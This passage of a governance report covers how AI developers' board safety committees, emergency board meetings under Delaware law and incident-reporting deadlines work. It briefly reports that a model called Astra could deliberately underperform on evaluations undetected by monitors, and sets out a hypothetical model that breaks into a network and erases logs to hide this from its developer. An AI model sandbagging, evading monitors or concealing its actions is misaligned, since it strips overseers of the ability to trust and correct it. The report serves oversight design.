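Kolter said the agreements with California and Delaware largely confirmed powers the committee already had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). But OpenAI's board could presumably have taken those powers back by a vote. A commitment to a state's attorney general is harder to withdraw, because the attorney general may take action if the company breaks it.

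| Date | Chair | Altman a member? | Power over releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Taylor | Yes | Recommends to the full board |
| September 2024 | Kolter | No | Can delay a release, along with the full board |
| October 2025 | Kolter | No | Can halt a release even if it meets company thresholds |

#### Whether it has stopped anything

There is no publicly documented case of the committee halting a release. Kolter told O'Brien that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", but would not say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. He said its remit was wide, including stolen model weights, cyberattacks, biological weapons and users' mental health.

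It is also unclear whether the committee ordered, approved or only heard about OpenAI's two-week training pause of August 2026, which OpenAI announced as the company's own decision. The pause applied to reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the models the company was preparing to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold afterwards while smaller ones continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* links the slowdown to the Hugging Face break-in and the early evidence about Astra's cyber capabilities.

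The same uncertainty applies to Astra's release in September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the seven most important things to know about the safety of the launch, and a review by the committee isn't among them. The committee may well have discussed Astra at length, but outsiders can't tell. They also can't tell whether the committee's powers cover training as well as releases. OpenAI Foundation describes the committee's role as governing safety and security practices across all of OpenAI, which could include training. But the power to halt that Stokel-Walker describes concerns releases, and the Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal test.

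#### How independent its members are

Kolter sits only on the Foundation's board. He can attend the company's board meetings and see the safety information that board receives, but he has no vote there. In late 2025 the committee's other three members sat on both boards. These directors learn about the company's plans sooner than an outsider would, but they are also responsible for a business that earns money from the launches they may have to stop. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, said that with so many shared directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Even directors who serve only the Foundation have some reason to care about profits, because its stake in the company pays for its charitable work.

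Paul Christiano joined the committee on September 9, 2026. He led OpenAI's research on aligning AI with human intentions from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, though Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both the Foundation and the company. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates AI models, but he will recuse himself there from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

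Christiano is unlikely to defer to management. He has warned that AI development could lead to an irreversible loss of human control, and that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level (Jordan News, *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board*). But if the three members who sat on both boards in 2025 still serve on both, they could outvote him and Kolter.

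Jordan News also describes the committee as having "final authority" over releases, which overstates its role. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a release that management has approved goes ahead unless the committee steps in.

### What other developers disclose

Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, reports that Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus describes a board safety and risk committee that helps oversee the safety and security of the company's models. Before each release, an Anthropic staff team analyzes how the model could help cyberattackers. Based on the findings, the company may delay the model, restrict access to it or keep it from general use.

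"Helps oversee" implies much less authority than a power to halt, and Anthropic's policy normally leaves the final decision to two executives. Sharma, who advises standards bodies on AI risk, says investors should ask how the company would resolve a disagreement among management, the board and the Trust.

Who sits on the committee will matter too. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), Anthropic's board had six directors in October 2026, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, and one vacant seat. Nasdaq, where Anthropic listed its shares, requires companies to have an independent audit committee but has no such rule for safety committees. Anthropic can therefore decide whether executives such as the Amodeis may sit on its safety committee.

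Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI included board oversight in their assessment of twelve developers' safety frameworks as they stood in 2025. They scored each framework on a scale from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. One researcher did the initial governance scoring, and two others checked all the scores for consistency.

They found board-level risk committee oversight at only three developers, and even that is a generous count:

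- OpenAI scored 90% for its Safety and Security Committee.
- Naver, a South Korean internet company, also scored 90%. Its framework leaves final decisions to the board or the board's risk management committee.
- Anthropic scored 25%. Its board approved the policy and received reports, but the policy named no risk committee.

The other nine scored 10% or less. Google DeepMind's framework, for example, refers only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies".

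Naver's arrangement gives directors more formal control than OpenAI's does, because someone at board level has to approve the decision. It is also tested less, since Naver doesn't release frontier models every week.

A company with an active safety committee could score zero if it described the committee outside its framework, as Anthropic later did in its prospectus. A high score doesn't show that a committee works well, because Stelling and colleagues scored whether a commitment existed and how detailed it was, but didn't check whether the company kept it.

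### Choosing how the committee works

#### Meeting rhythm

A monthly committee would still miss most releases due within two weeks. Meeting more often and shortening the time allowed for papers both help, and the shorter time is easier to manage when the same few directors follow the same models all year.

| | Monthly, papers 7 days ahead | Every two weeks, papers 2 days ahead | Weekly, papers 2 days ahead |
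|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait for a vote | 22 days | 9 days | 5.5 days |
| Longest wait | 37 days | 16 days | 9 days |
| Chance of a vote within 7 days | None | 36% | 71% |
| Chance of a vote within 14 days | 23% | 86% | 100% |
| Meetings a year | 12 | 26 | 52 |

Meeting every two weeks is probably the best starting point. That is 26 meetings a year, still fewer than the busiest audit committee in the S&P 500 holds, and the chair can cancel one if there is nothing to decide. Weekly meetings would make sense when the company is preparing a model at a new capability level. Members like Kolter, who directs a university department, and D'Angelo, who runs Quora, would find it hard to meet that often all year.

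#### Quorum at short notice

Some releases need a decision in less than a week, so the charter should also specify how many members must join an urgent call. Suppose the committee has five members, each with a 70% chance of being free within a few hours. Requiring three gives the committee an 84% chance of a quorum. Requiring two raises that to 97%, but two people could then approve a dangerous model.

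A charter can avoid this trade-off by making it easier to stop a release than to approve one. Any single member could hold a release for 72 hours, while approving it or extending the hold would require at least three members. If members' absences were independent, the chance that at least one of the five is free would be 99.8%. The true figure would be lower because directors tend to be away at the same times, such as late December. A member could delay a launch for no good reason, so the charter should require a written explanation for each hold and let a majority lift it early.

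#### Direct access to test results

A committee that sees only management's summary can approve a model without knowing what worried the people who tested it. OpenAI's directors are supposed to have regular contact with safety staff, which helps. But Stelling and colleagues point out that OpenAI's framework allows the company's leaders to make decisions without the Safety Advisory Group. If the committee relied on the group's recommendations for information, it might not hear about those decisions.

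Members should be able to open the test results themselves, including failed and repeated runs, and talk to the testers without executives present. They should also read any written objections. For example, OpenAI found Astra better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but harder to monitor through its written reasoning. In tests where OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being caught. A committee told only about the improved alignment would miss a reason to doubt some of the tests it was relying on.

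#### Advisers and money

Most directors need help to understand such results, and the people who can best explain them usually work for the company. When OpenAI formed its committee, it retained two former government officials, Rob Joyce and John Carlin, to advise on security. An adviser whom management chooses and pays may be reluctant to recommend a delay. US securities rules address a similar problem by giving the audit committees of listed companies the right to choose advisers at the company's expense, and a board can give its safety committee the same right.

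One or two permanent technical staff would probably be more useful than consultants, because they could follow every release. Nathan Calvin, a critic of OpenAI at the AI policy nonprofit Encode, told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic" about Kolter's committee, particularly if it could hire staff. The technical staff should report to the committee's chair, who would also set their pay.

A committee may hesitate to stop a launch if the delay would cause a financial crisis. Sharma suggests that before approving a launch, the board should ask the chief financial officer to model the effects of a 90-day delay, including those on computing bills, promises to customers and executives' pay. The board would also learn of any bonuses that depend on launch dates, which give executives a reason to resist delay.

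#### What silence means

The charter has to specify what happens when members don't respond. At OpenAI, silence counts as approval. This keeps releases moving, but an executive could send test results on Friday evening and launch on Monday morning, before anyone had read them. If silence counts as refusal, the executive has to get an answer before launching, but a member on a long flight could delay a useful product.

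If the committee does not respond, its silence should mean refusal for models that the sorting rule sends to it, since the rule has already identified them as potentially severe or new. Silence can mean approval for updates that management only has to report. Neither rule should delay a withdrawal or an urgent repair.

The design choices fit into a short charter:

| Part | Sample term |
|---|---|
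| Members | Five directors, none of them executives and at least two with technical knowledge of AI |
| Meetings | Every two weeks, with papers two days ahead, and urgent calls when needed |
| Approval | At least three members must vote in favor |
| Hold | Any member can stop a release for 72 hours, giving reasons in writing; a majority can lift the hold or extend it |
| Scope | Training, internal deployment and public releases |
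| Information | Full test results, written objections and private meetings with testers |
| Advisers | Staff and outside experts whom the committee chooses and the company pays for |
| Silence | Refusal for releases that need the committee's vote, approval for those that management only reports |
| Restart | The committee specifies what must change before a held release can go ahead |

### Whether the committee becomes a rubber stamp

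One objection is that a committee briefed on every launch will end up approving everything. At its recent pace, OpenAI makes about 56 model releases a year. The team that wants to launch usually writes the briefing, committee members have other jobs, and after the first thirty models turn out fine, few will read the next test results as carefully. The committee could then make things worse, because executives could point to its approval after an accident. Calvin similarly worried that OpenAI's commitments could turn out to be "just the words on paper".

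The lack of any documented halt at OpenAI is weak evidence for this. Suppose a committee reviews 56 releases a year and always recognizes one that it should stop. If 1% of releases deserve to be stopped, it would have a 57% chance of finding none in a year. If 5% do, the chance falls to 6%, and a year without a halt would look suspicious. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the true rate, and the committee may lower it, because staff who expect hard questions from Kolter and Christiano have a reason to fix problems before the briefing or postpone the launch themselves.

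Still, the objection is right that the committee shouldn't be briefed on every launch. It should vote only on releases that the sorting rule sends to it and get a short notice of the rest. It can then spend an hour on a model like GPT-6 Cyber and no meeting time on a repair to image reading. Members could also pick a few routine updates at random each quarter and check whether management was right to call them routine.

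A board can also test whether the committee is paying attention. Once or twice a year, the chair could have committee staff insert a practice case into the papers, such as an invented update with a missing test result, and see whether anyone notices before the vote. The committee could also publish how many releases it considered each year, how many it held and how many it approved with conditions. Annual totals would reveal very little about individual models, for which Kolter's concern about confidentiality is reasonable.

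## Convening the board within hours

A safety committee can settle most urgent questions about releases. If its members are deadlocked or unavailable, or the board has reserved the decision for itself, the directors have to meet outside the regular schedule, perhaps overnight. Delaware law lets them meet by video call within hours if the company's own rules allow such short notice and the company secretary follows those rules.

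### Calling the meeting

The secretary first checks who may call a special meeting and how much notice each director must get. Delaware's statute leaves both to the bylaws, a company's internal rules. Under the public bylaws of Alphabet, whose board oversees Google DeepMind, the chair, the chief executive, the secretary or any two directors can call a special meeting. Directors must get at least 24 hours' notice by phone or email, or four days' by post, and the notice doesn't have to state the meeting's purpose.

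An independent director at Alphabet who is worried about a model therefore needs help from the chair, the secretary or one other director to call a meeting. Anthropic's chair is also its president, so under rules like Alphabet's, its independent directors might need an ally to call a meeting that management didn't want. A developer can avoid this by letting the chair of the safety committee call a meeting alone.

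Alphabet's notice terms apply to its committees too. If a developer copied them, its safety committee would also need 24 hours' notice for an urgent call, regardless of its charter.

Under Section 229 of the Delaware Code, directors can waive notice of a meeting in writing or by email, before or after it takes place. Attending also counts as a waiver, unless the director comes to object at the start that the meeting was not lawfully called. A board can therefore convene within 20 minutes if every director either joins or waives notice.

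One director on a long flight can prevent a board from meeting within hours. In *Barbey v. Cerego*, the Delaware Court of Chancery found that a director had not received the notice that the bylaws required for a special meeting, and treated everything the board did at that meeting as void. But under notice terms like Alphabet's, the meeting can go ahead if the secretary emails the notice 24 hours ahead, even if the director never opens it.

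### Reaching a decision

Section 141(i) of the Delaware General Corporation Law lets directors meet by phone or video as long as everyone taking part can hear each other, so a group chat doesn't count as a meeting.

Section 141(b) sets the quorum at a majority of the whole board, though bylaws can raise it or lower it to as little as one third. Decisions require a majority of the directors present. On a seven-member board, four directors make a quorum, and three of those four can vote to withdraw a model.

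Directors can also act without a meeting by written consent, and an email is enough, but Section 141(f) requires every director to agree. A single director can therefore prevent a decision by being unreachable or by opposing it and not replying. At a properly called meeting, the board can act despite one director's absence or opposition.

The difference is large even on a small board. The table assumes that each director has a 70% chance of being free, as in the safety committee example, and that the secretary has given proper notice.

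| Route | Directors needed | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting of a seven-member board | 4 of 7 | 87% |
| The same meeting with one seat vacant | 4 of 6 | 74% |
| Written consent of a seven-member board | 7 of 7 | 8% |
| Written consent of a five-member committee | 5 of 5 | 17% |

The second row follows Alphabet's bylaws, which count empty seats when setting the quorum. The last two rows also assume that everybody agrees, so the real chances are lower.

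Directors can also sign a written consent in advance that takes effect when a stated event happens, such as a model failing a particular test. A board could use this to order a withdrawal before knowing whether it would be needed. But the consent must take effect within 60 days, which is shorter than a quarterly board cycle, and any director can revoke consent before it takes effect. A standing delegation to management lasts longer and doesn't depend on all the directors continuing to agree.

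If the full board can't get a quorum, a committee may be able to decide instead. Under Section 141(c), the board can name alternate members for the committee in advance to replace anyone absent. This is better than lowering the quorum because the same number of people still check the decision.

### Emergency bylaws and later repairs

Section 110, *Emergency bylaws and other powers in emergency* (2024), relaxes these rules only during a nuclear disaster, a catastrophe such as an epidemic, an attack on the United States or on a place where the company does business or usually holds its meetings, or a similar emergency. In such an emergency, the company needs to notify only the directors it can feasibly reach. Its emergency bylaws can let any officer or director call a meeting and count whoever attends as a quorum.

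A fault in one company's model would almost certainly not qualify as an emergency. A model that shut down hospitals across several states might, but a developer shouldn't plan on it. Unless the emergency bylaws provide otherwise, executives who attend count as directors if the meeting needs them for a quorum. The people who released a model could then vote on whether to withdraw it. The board can prevent this by approving a list of substitute directors beforehand, which doesn't have to include executives.

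If the secretary later finds a mistake, such as a missing notice, the board can often repair it under Section 204, *Ratification of defective corporate acts and stock* (2024). The directors pass a resolution identifying the act, its date and what was wrong with its approval, and the repair takes effect from the original date. The company must notify shareholders, which a listed company can do through a securities filing, and they generally have 120 days to challenge the ratification. The new vote has to meet the quorum and majority that the original decision required, so a board can't use ratification to pass a proposal that never had enough support. Ratification also can't undo harm that an unauthorized release has already caused.

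### The rules for a nonprofit parent

The OpenAI Foundation began in December 2015 as a Delaware nonstock corporation, which has no shares, according to the certificate in a California filing by OpenAI (2017). Section 114, *Application of chapter to nonstock corporations* (2024), sets out which company rules apply to nonstock corporations, and all of those above do. Section 141 applies by its own terms, Section 204 applies even to nonprofits, and Sections 110 and 229 apply with "governing body" in place of "board of directors".

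Section 141(j) makes an exception for nonstock corporations, whose certificates can set a quorum below one third or replace the usual arrangements altogether. Checking whether a Foundation vote was valid therefore requires reading the Foundation's certificate and bylaws as well as the statute.

Under an October memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), directors on OpenAI's company board must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security questions. If they hold an emergency meeting on whether to withdraw a model, they should not count the lost revenue as a reason to keep it available.

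### What directors may hide from a colleague

The most sensitive emergency meeting is one about an executive who also sits on the board. In the Delaware Supreme Court case *Klaassen v. Allegro Development Corporation* (2014), four of a software company's five directors decided to replace the fifth, Eldon Klaassen, who was the company's founder and chief executive. They planned to replace him at a scheduled meeting in November 2012 and didn't warn him, because he still had access to the company's intellectual property, bank accounts and employees. One of them emailed him a false reason for inviting the company's lawyer.

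The court held that directors are not entitled to advance notice of what will come up at a regular meeting. The false email could at most make the dismissal voidable, so the dismissal stood unless a court set it aside. Klaassen had lost his right to object because he had offered to help his successor, negotiated for a consulting job, joined a board committee and waited seven months to sue.

Directors of an AI developer might have a similar worry about a chief executive with access to the model weights. They could take away his authority over releases without warning at a regular meeting, but before a special meeting they have to notify him like every other director. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb discusses this difference in *Terminating the CEO*. The notice may not have to state the meeting's purpose, but it can't mislead him about it.

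In 2025, Altumind, a Delaware company, issued a misleading agenda for a special meeting. It proposed recognition and a bigger role for an officer, Alireza Naderi, but the directors who attended voted to remove him. JD Supra's *Bait-and-Switch Board Meetings* explains that the court found the removal voidable and left him in his post. Lying to get a quorum can also invalidate a board's decisions. In *Bäcker v. Palisades*, a director had deceived a colleague into attending, and the trial court threw out what the board did next even if it was technically legal. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld that ruling.

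A developer's board can give honest notice of a meeting and still protect the company if it has authorized one director to suspend the chief executive's power over releases. That director can use this authority just before the notice goes out.

### Deciding too quickly

Following the procedure doesn't protect directors who decide without knowing enough. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court considered the sale of Trans Union, a railcar leasing company. Its chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, had negotiated a price of $55 a share and called a special meeting on one day's notice, without telling most of the directors why. He spoke for about 20 minutes. The directors approved the sale after about two hours, without a written summary of the deal or a study of the company's value, and without having read the merger agreement.

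The court found the directors grossly negligent, even though $55 a share was well above the market price. The case later settled for $23.5 million. Since 1986, Delaware has let companies protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies do. Shareholders can still ask a court to block a badly informed decision.

Two hours can be enough time for a board to decide. The court stressed that Trans Union faced no crisis or emergency, so its directors did not have to decide that day. Directors with a dangerous model on the market have a good reason to withdraw it on incomplete evidence. They would have a much weaker reason to re-release it that afternoon after a 20-minute presentation by the executive who wants it released.

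### A decision that did not hold

Four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman on Friday, November 17, 2023. Four is the minimum quorum for a six-member board under Delaware's default rule. The four directors could not have acted by written consent, because Altman and Greg Brockman, the chair, would both have had to sign.

It is less clear whether the four followed the rules on notice. Brockman said he hadn't known about the meeting beforehand, according to Fortune (2023). If it was a special meeting and the bylaws entitled him to notice, the dismissal could have been void. No court decided the question, because the board reversed itself first.

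Over 90% of the staff demanded Altman's return and threatened to leave for Microsoft (Foley & Lardner, 2024). They included Mira Murati, whom the board had just made interim chief executive. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power and, as Fortune pointed out, could withhold it. The directors had said only that Altman was not "consistently candid" with them. Altman was back four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker).

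The board's legal power was enough to remove Altman on Friday. To make the decision last, the board also needed an interim chief executive who agreed with it, an explanation that employees would accept and some understanding with Microsoft. It could have sought all three beforehand, but Altman might have found out.

Withdrawing a model should be easier than dismissing a popular chief executive, because staff can examine the evidence and keep their jobs. But the board still depends on some of the same staff, because directors need an engineer to switch the model off. If a cloud company runs its own copy, its staff have to switch that off too, and the contract should require this within a stated time.

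The chief executive might also refuse to withdraw a model. Dismissal is slow, and at OpenAI it may have become harder. *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026), a brief item on the e-commerce news site Shopifreaks, reports that dismissal now requires two thirds of the company's nonemployee directors, where a simple majority of the nonprofit board used to be enough. The item relies on an analysis by David Schizer, the expert witness for Musk's side. The OpenAI Foundation can also replace the company's directors, according to the advocacy campaign Not For Private Gain. For a faster remedy, a board can instruct the engineers in advance to carry out any recorded decision to withdraw a model, even if the chief executive objects.

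### Twenty-four hours from alarm to decision

Suppose a developer's monitoring detects at 2 a.m. that a model working for a customer has broken into another company's network. The developer has a seven-member board, and its bylaws allow safety meetings on six hours' notice.

| Hours after the alarm | Time | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2:00 a.m. | The alarm reaches the manager on duty |
| 0:20 | 2:20 a.m. | The manager checks the logs, withdraws the model and moves customers to an earlier version |
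| 1 | 3:00 a.m. | The secretary emails and phones every director with notice of a video meeting at 9 a.m. and its purpose |
| 5 | 7:00 a.m. | Directors receive a three-page paper |
| 7 | 9:00 a.m. | The secretary confirms a quorum, and the meeting starts |
| 9 | 11:00 a.m. | The board votes |
| 10 | Noon | The secretary sends the written decision to directors, engineers and cloud partners |

Under Alphabet's notice terms, the meeting could not start until 3 a.m. the next day, 25 hours after the alarm, unless every absent director waived notice. A developer that wants its board to decide within a day has to shorten the notice period in its bylaws before an emergency.

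The six hours also give staff time to write the paper. It can be rough, but it should cover what the model did, how many customers were using it, whether other models share the fault, what the staff don't yet know, and who disagrees with the withdrawal. Directors should question the safety staff without executives present for part of the meeting. A different manager should handle any reports to regulators, whose deadlines may already be running.

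The board's resolution should list the model versions and uses it covers, the evidence directors want before a restart, and when they will meet again. A resolution only to "withdraw the model" could leave it running inside the company, where it may have more access than any customer gave it.

The secretary should write down the board's decision before the call ends and read it back. In the Altumind case, *Ghatty v. Mudili* (2025), the Delaware Court of Chancery found no minutes from the time of the March 20 meeting, and the resolutions describing what the board had done were dated April 8, 19 days later. An engineer deciding whether to switch a model back on can't wait that long to learn what the directors decided.

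If only three directors join at 9 a.m., they lack a quorum and can't act for the company. Under bylaws like Alphabet's, they can adjourn to a later time without new notice. They might try again at 3 p.m. and 10 p.m. while the secretary keeps phoning the others, or leave the decision to the safety committee if it has the authority. If neither the board nor the committee can decide by 2 a.m., the secretary records that, and the model stays offline until directors vote.

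### Stopping a model and starting it again

The default works only because the manager on duty withdrew the model without asking the board. Even this quick timeline leaves nine hours between the alarm and the vote. Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 went on for 16 hours. A board could have met in time to stop some of them, but an engineer with clear authority could have acted in minutes.

The manager will often have to act before knowing whether the alarm is real. Suppose that withdrawing the model costs the company and its customers $500,000 an hour, and that a real fault would do $10 million of damage an hour. Withdrawing it is worthwhile if the chance of a real fault is above 5%. At a 20% chance, leaving the model on for the nine hours until the vote would cause an expected $18 million of damage, while withdrawing it would cost $4.5 million. The manager won't have figures this precise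 at the time, but only needs to know that the possible damage is much larger than the cost of an outage.

Restarting a model is rarely as urgent as stopping it. The company can spend another day on tests, and each hour offline costs roughly as much as the last. Executives are also under more pressure by then, because customers are complaining and competitors are offering a replacement. Directors who don't run the product are better placed to ask whether the fault has been fixed. The board should therefore delegate the power to stop a model as widely as it safely can, but only the board or the safety committee should be able to restart one after a serious alarm.

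One objection to this rule is that it would make staff less willing to stop a model. A manager who knows that a false alarm will take the product offline until directors can meet may wait for more evidence, which is the delay the rule is meant to prevent. Withdrawing a model can also hurt people who rely on it, such as a security team using it to fight off an attack.

Having a replacement ready deals with much of this. OpenAI ended the GPT-4o sycophancy problem by restoring the previous version. A manager should be able to do the same without a vote if the earlier version doesn't share the fault. The board can also let management restart the model if a monitoring fault set off the alarm. The head of safety and an engineer who didn't build the model should both confirm this in writing, and the secretary should send their explanation to every director before the model goes back online. If either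 has doubts, the model stays off and the directors meet as planned.

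## Meeting incident deadlines shorter than the board cycle

A company may owe several governments an incident report while its directors are still deciding whether a dangerous model stays off. The deadlines range from 24 hours to 15 days. A board that meets quarterly would usually miss all of them, so it has to delegate the reporting before any incident happens.

### The deadlines and what starts them

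California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. The text of the law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), gives a developer 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. There are four kinds:

- Somebody steals or tampers with a model's weights, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A model causes harm on a catastrophic scale, such as a cyberattack that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage.
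- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

If the developer discovers that such an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority.

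New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define these incidents in the same way (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*) but allow only 72 hours to report them. Neither law takes effect until January 1, 2027. New York's 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Both states also have a 24-hour rule for imminent danger, according to METR's summary (2026).

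The EU's deadlines come from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code on how developers of general-purpose AI can comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. The time allowed depends on the harm and is counted from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to trigger the deadline. Meta hasn't signed, but the AI Act still requires it to report serious incidents without undue delay.

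A rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023 also requires companies whose shares trade in the US to publicly disclose a material cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. They must make that decision without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident. An incident is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The rule applies to Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, and to Anthropic since it listed its shares in November 2026, but not to OpenAI, which is not publicly traded. Bank trade groups asked the SEC in 2025 to repeal the rule, so companies may want to check whether its terms have changed.

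| Rule | In force | Deadline | What starts the clock | Chance of a quarterly meeting in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, imminent danger | January 2026 | 24 hours | Discovering the danger | 1% |
| SB 53, other critical safety incidents | January 2026 | 15 days | Discovering the incident | 16% |
| RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | Determination or reasonable belief | 3% |
| EU code, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | August 2025 | 2 days | Awareness of the model's involvement | 2% |
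| EU code, serious cyber breach | August 2025 | 5 days | Same | 5% |
| EU code, a death | August 2025 | 10 days | Same | 11% |
| EU code, other serious harm | August 2025 | 15 days | Same | 16% |
| SEC rule | December 2023 | 4 business days | Finding the incident material | 4% to 7% |

The last column shows the chance that a quarterly meeting falls within each deadline, calculated by dividing the deadline by the 91 days between meetings. If directors need their papers a week ahead, that chance falls to 9% for a 15-day deadline, 3% for a 10-day deadline and zero for the rest.

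None of these rules requires directors to approve or sign a report. SB 53 puts the duty to report on the company and mentions directors only in connection with staff complaints. A large developer must share anonymous safety complaints, and its responses, with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except anyone a complaint accuses. The EU code expects a board committee or a similar independent body to oversee risk management, while executives manage the response to incidents. The SEC requires an authorized officer to sign the filing and asks companies to describe each year how the board oversees cyber risk. A company may let a board committee decide whether an incident is material, but the SEC said when it adopted the rule that deliberately postponing the committee's meeting would be unreasonable delay.

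A quarterly board can keep up with one kind of report, the summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of its models. Large developers must send this summary to California every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. New York will also require a summary every three months. If the company sets the due date two weeks after each board meeting, directors can read the summary first and staff have time to answer their questions.

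### One incident under every deadline

Suppose the 2 a.m. alarm in the emergency timeline above, about a model breaking into another company's network, comes on Tuesday, February 2, 2027. By then the New York and Illinois laws are in force. The developer is publicly traded and has signed the EU code. It learns how serious the incident is in stages:

| February 2027 | What the company learns or decides | Report it now owes | Due |
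|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 2, 2:20 a.m. | Its model broke into the network | EU, five days | Sunday 7 |
| Wednesday 3, 10 a.m. | The model erased log entries to hide this from the developer | New York and Illinois, 72 hours | Saturday 6, 10 a.m. |
| | | California, 15 days | Thursday 18 |
| Wednesday 3, 4 p.m. | The break-in may have altered medication orders at a hospital | All three states, 24 hours | Thursday 4, 4 p.m. |
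| Thursday 4, 2 p.m. | Large customers suspend their contracts, and executives find the incident material | SEC, four business days | Wednesday 10 |

The erased logs matter more to the US authorities than the break-in. If the logs had not been erased, the incident would probably not count as a critical safety incident until somebody was hurt. Even with the erasure, lawyers could argue about whether the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The SEC's rule covers incidents that endanger the company's own systems or information, so it might not apply if the model had damaged only somebody else's.

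New facts can also shorten a deadline that is already running. If the company learned on Wednesday afternoon that the hospital's systems were beyond repair, the EU's two-day limit could apply instead of the five-day one. On a strict reading, that limit runs from Tuesday at 2:20 a.m., when the company learned that its model was involved, so staff would have about ten hours left.

The head of safety and the general counsel, or their deputies if they are away, should classify the incident together, because the decision requires knowing both what the model did and what the legal definitions mean. They make a first classification by noon on Tuesday and reclassify the incident at least daily, each time recording the time, the facts they had and any disagreement. If they can't agree on whether the incident is reportable, the company reports it.

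The company's officers can assess and report an incident without a director's permission. The general counsel signs the reports to the states and the EU. The chief financial officer signs the SEC filing after deciding with the chief executive and the general counsel that the incident is material.

The chair of the safety committee hears about the incident by 3 a.m. on Tuesday, when the secretary calls the emergency board meeting, and then receives each draft report. The chair can correct a draft or ask staff to file sooner, but can't postpone a report. The full board gets a paper before its Tuesday meeting, a short message whenever the classification changes, and a copy of every report on the day it goes out. At the next scheduled meeting, directors review the whole record, including anything staff decided not to report. Directors may not trade the company's shares while they know about a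 material incident that isn't public, so the secretary should also suspend their trading in the first message.

Writing the state reports should take little time. California requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. New York requires the same four items, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's Department of Financial Services has broad power to add rules. The company can therefore send California the New York text on Saturday, 12 days early, and amend it later.

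The first report the EU requires also has to cover the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. The company can leave gaps if it identifies them, and it can provide the root cause analysis later. It then sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is over, and a final report within 60 days after that. The company could send three updates between two quarterly board meetings.

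### How companies can miss a deadline

A deadline that depends on the company's own judgment is easy to put off. Executives can tell engineers to keep investigating and maintain that they haven't yet discovered a critical safety incident or determined that a cyber incident is material, and they may be right. Arnold and Llerena argue that staff often can't tell whether a model was deceptive until they have the information that a report is supposed to produce. New York's wording leaves less room for delay, because the deadline starts running when the company learns the facts, even if nobody has drawn a conclusion from them.

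A board can set a stricter rule, with a deadline that runs from the first alarm. Under this rule, if staff can't rule out a critical safety incident within 72 hours, the company files a report and says it is unsure. This will produce some unnecessary reports, and lawyers may worry about creating evidence for a lawsuit. California exempts the reports from its public records law, but the state can pass them to legislators, the governor and the federal government. The European Commission says a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, although act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* cautions that this has not yet been tested in practice.

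The fine is a weak reason to file on time. SB 53's $1 million maximum applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the largest fine for one late report is under 0.2% of annual revenue. Executives may worry more that their own staff will report the company to the attorney general. The law protects employees responsible for safety risks who do this if they have reasonable cause to believe the company has broken it.

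Reports can also contradict each other. In the example, lawyers, safety staff and accountants write to half a dozen authorities over two weeks, while the facts are still changing. The same event may be a serious breach in Brussels but not a critical safety incident in California, because the definitions differ. But if one report lists two companies reached by the model and another lists three, somebody will have to explain the discrepancy. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. Authorities may also compare the reports they receive, since the AI Act lets the European Commission exchange confidential information with other countries under an agreement.

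The company can avoid most contradictions by keeping one numbered fact sheet and writing every report from it. When a fact changes, staff check the reports they have already sent. Early counts are especially likely to change, because a later search of old records can turn up more break-ins, as it did at Anthropic.

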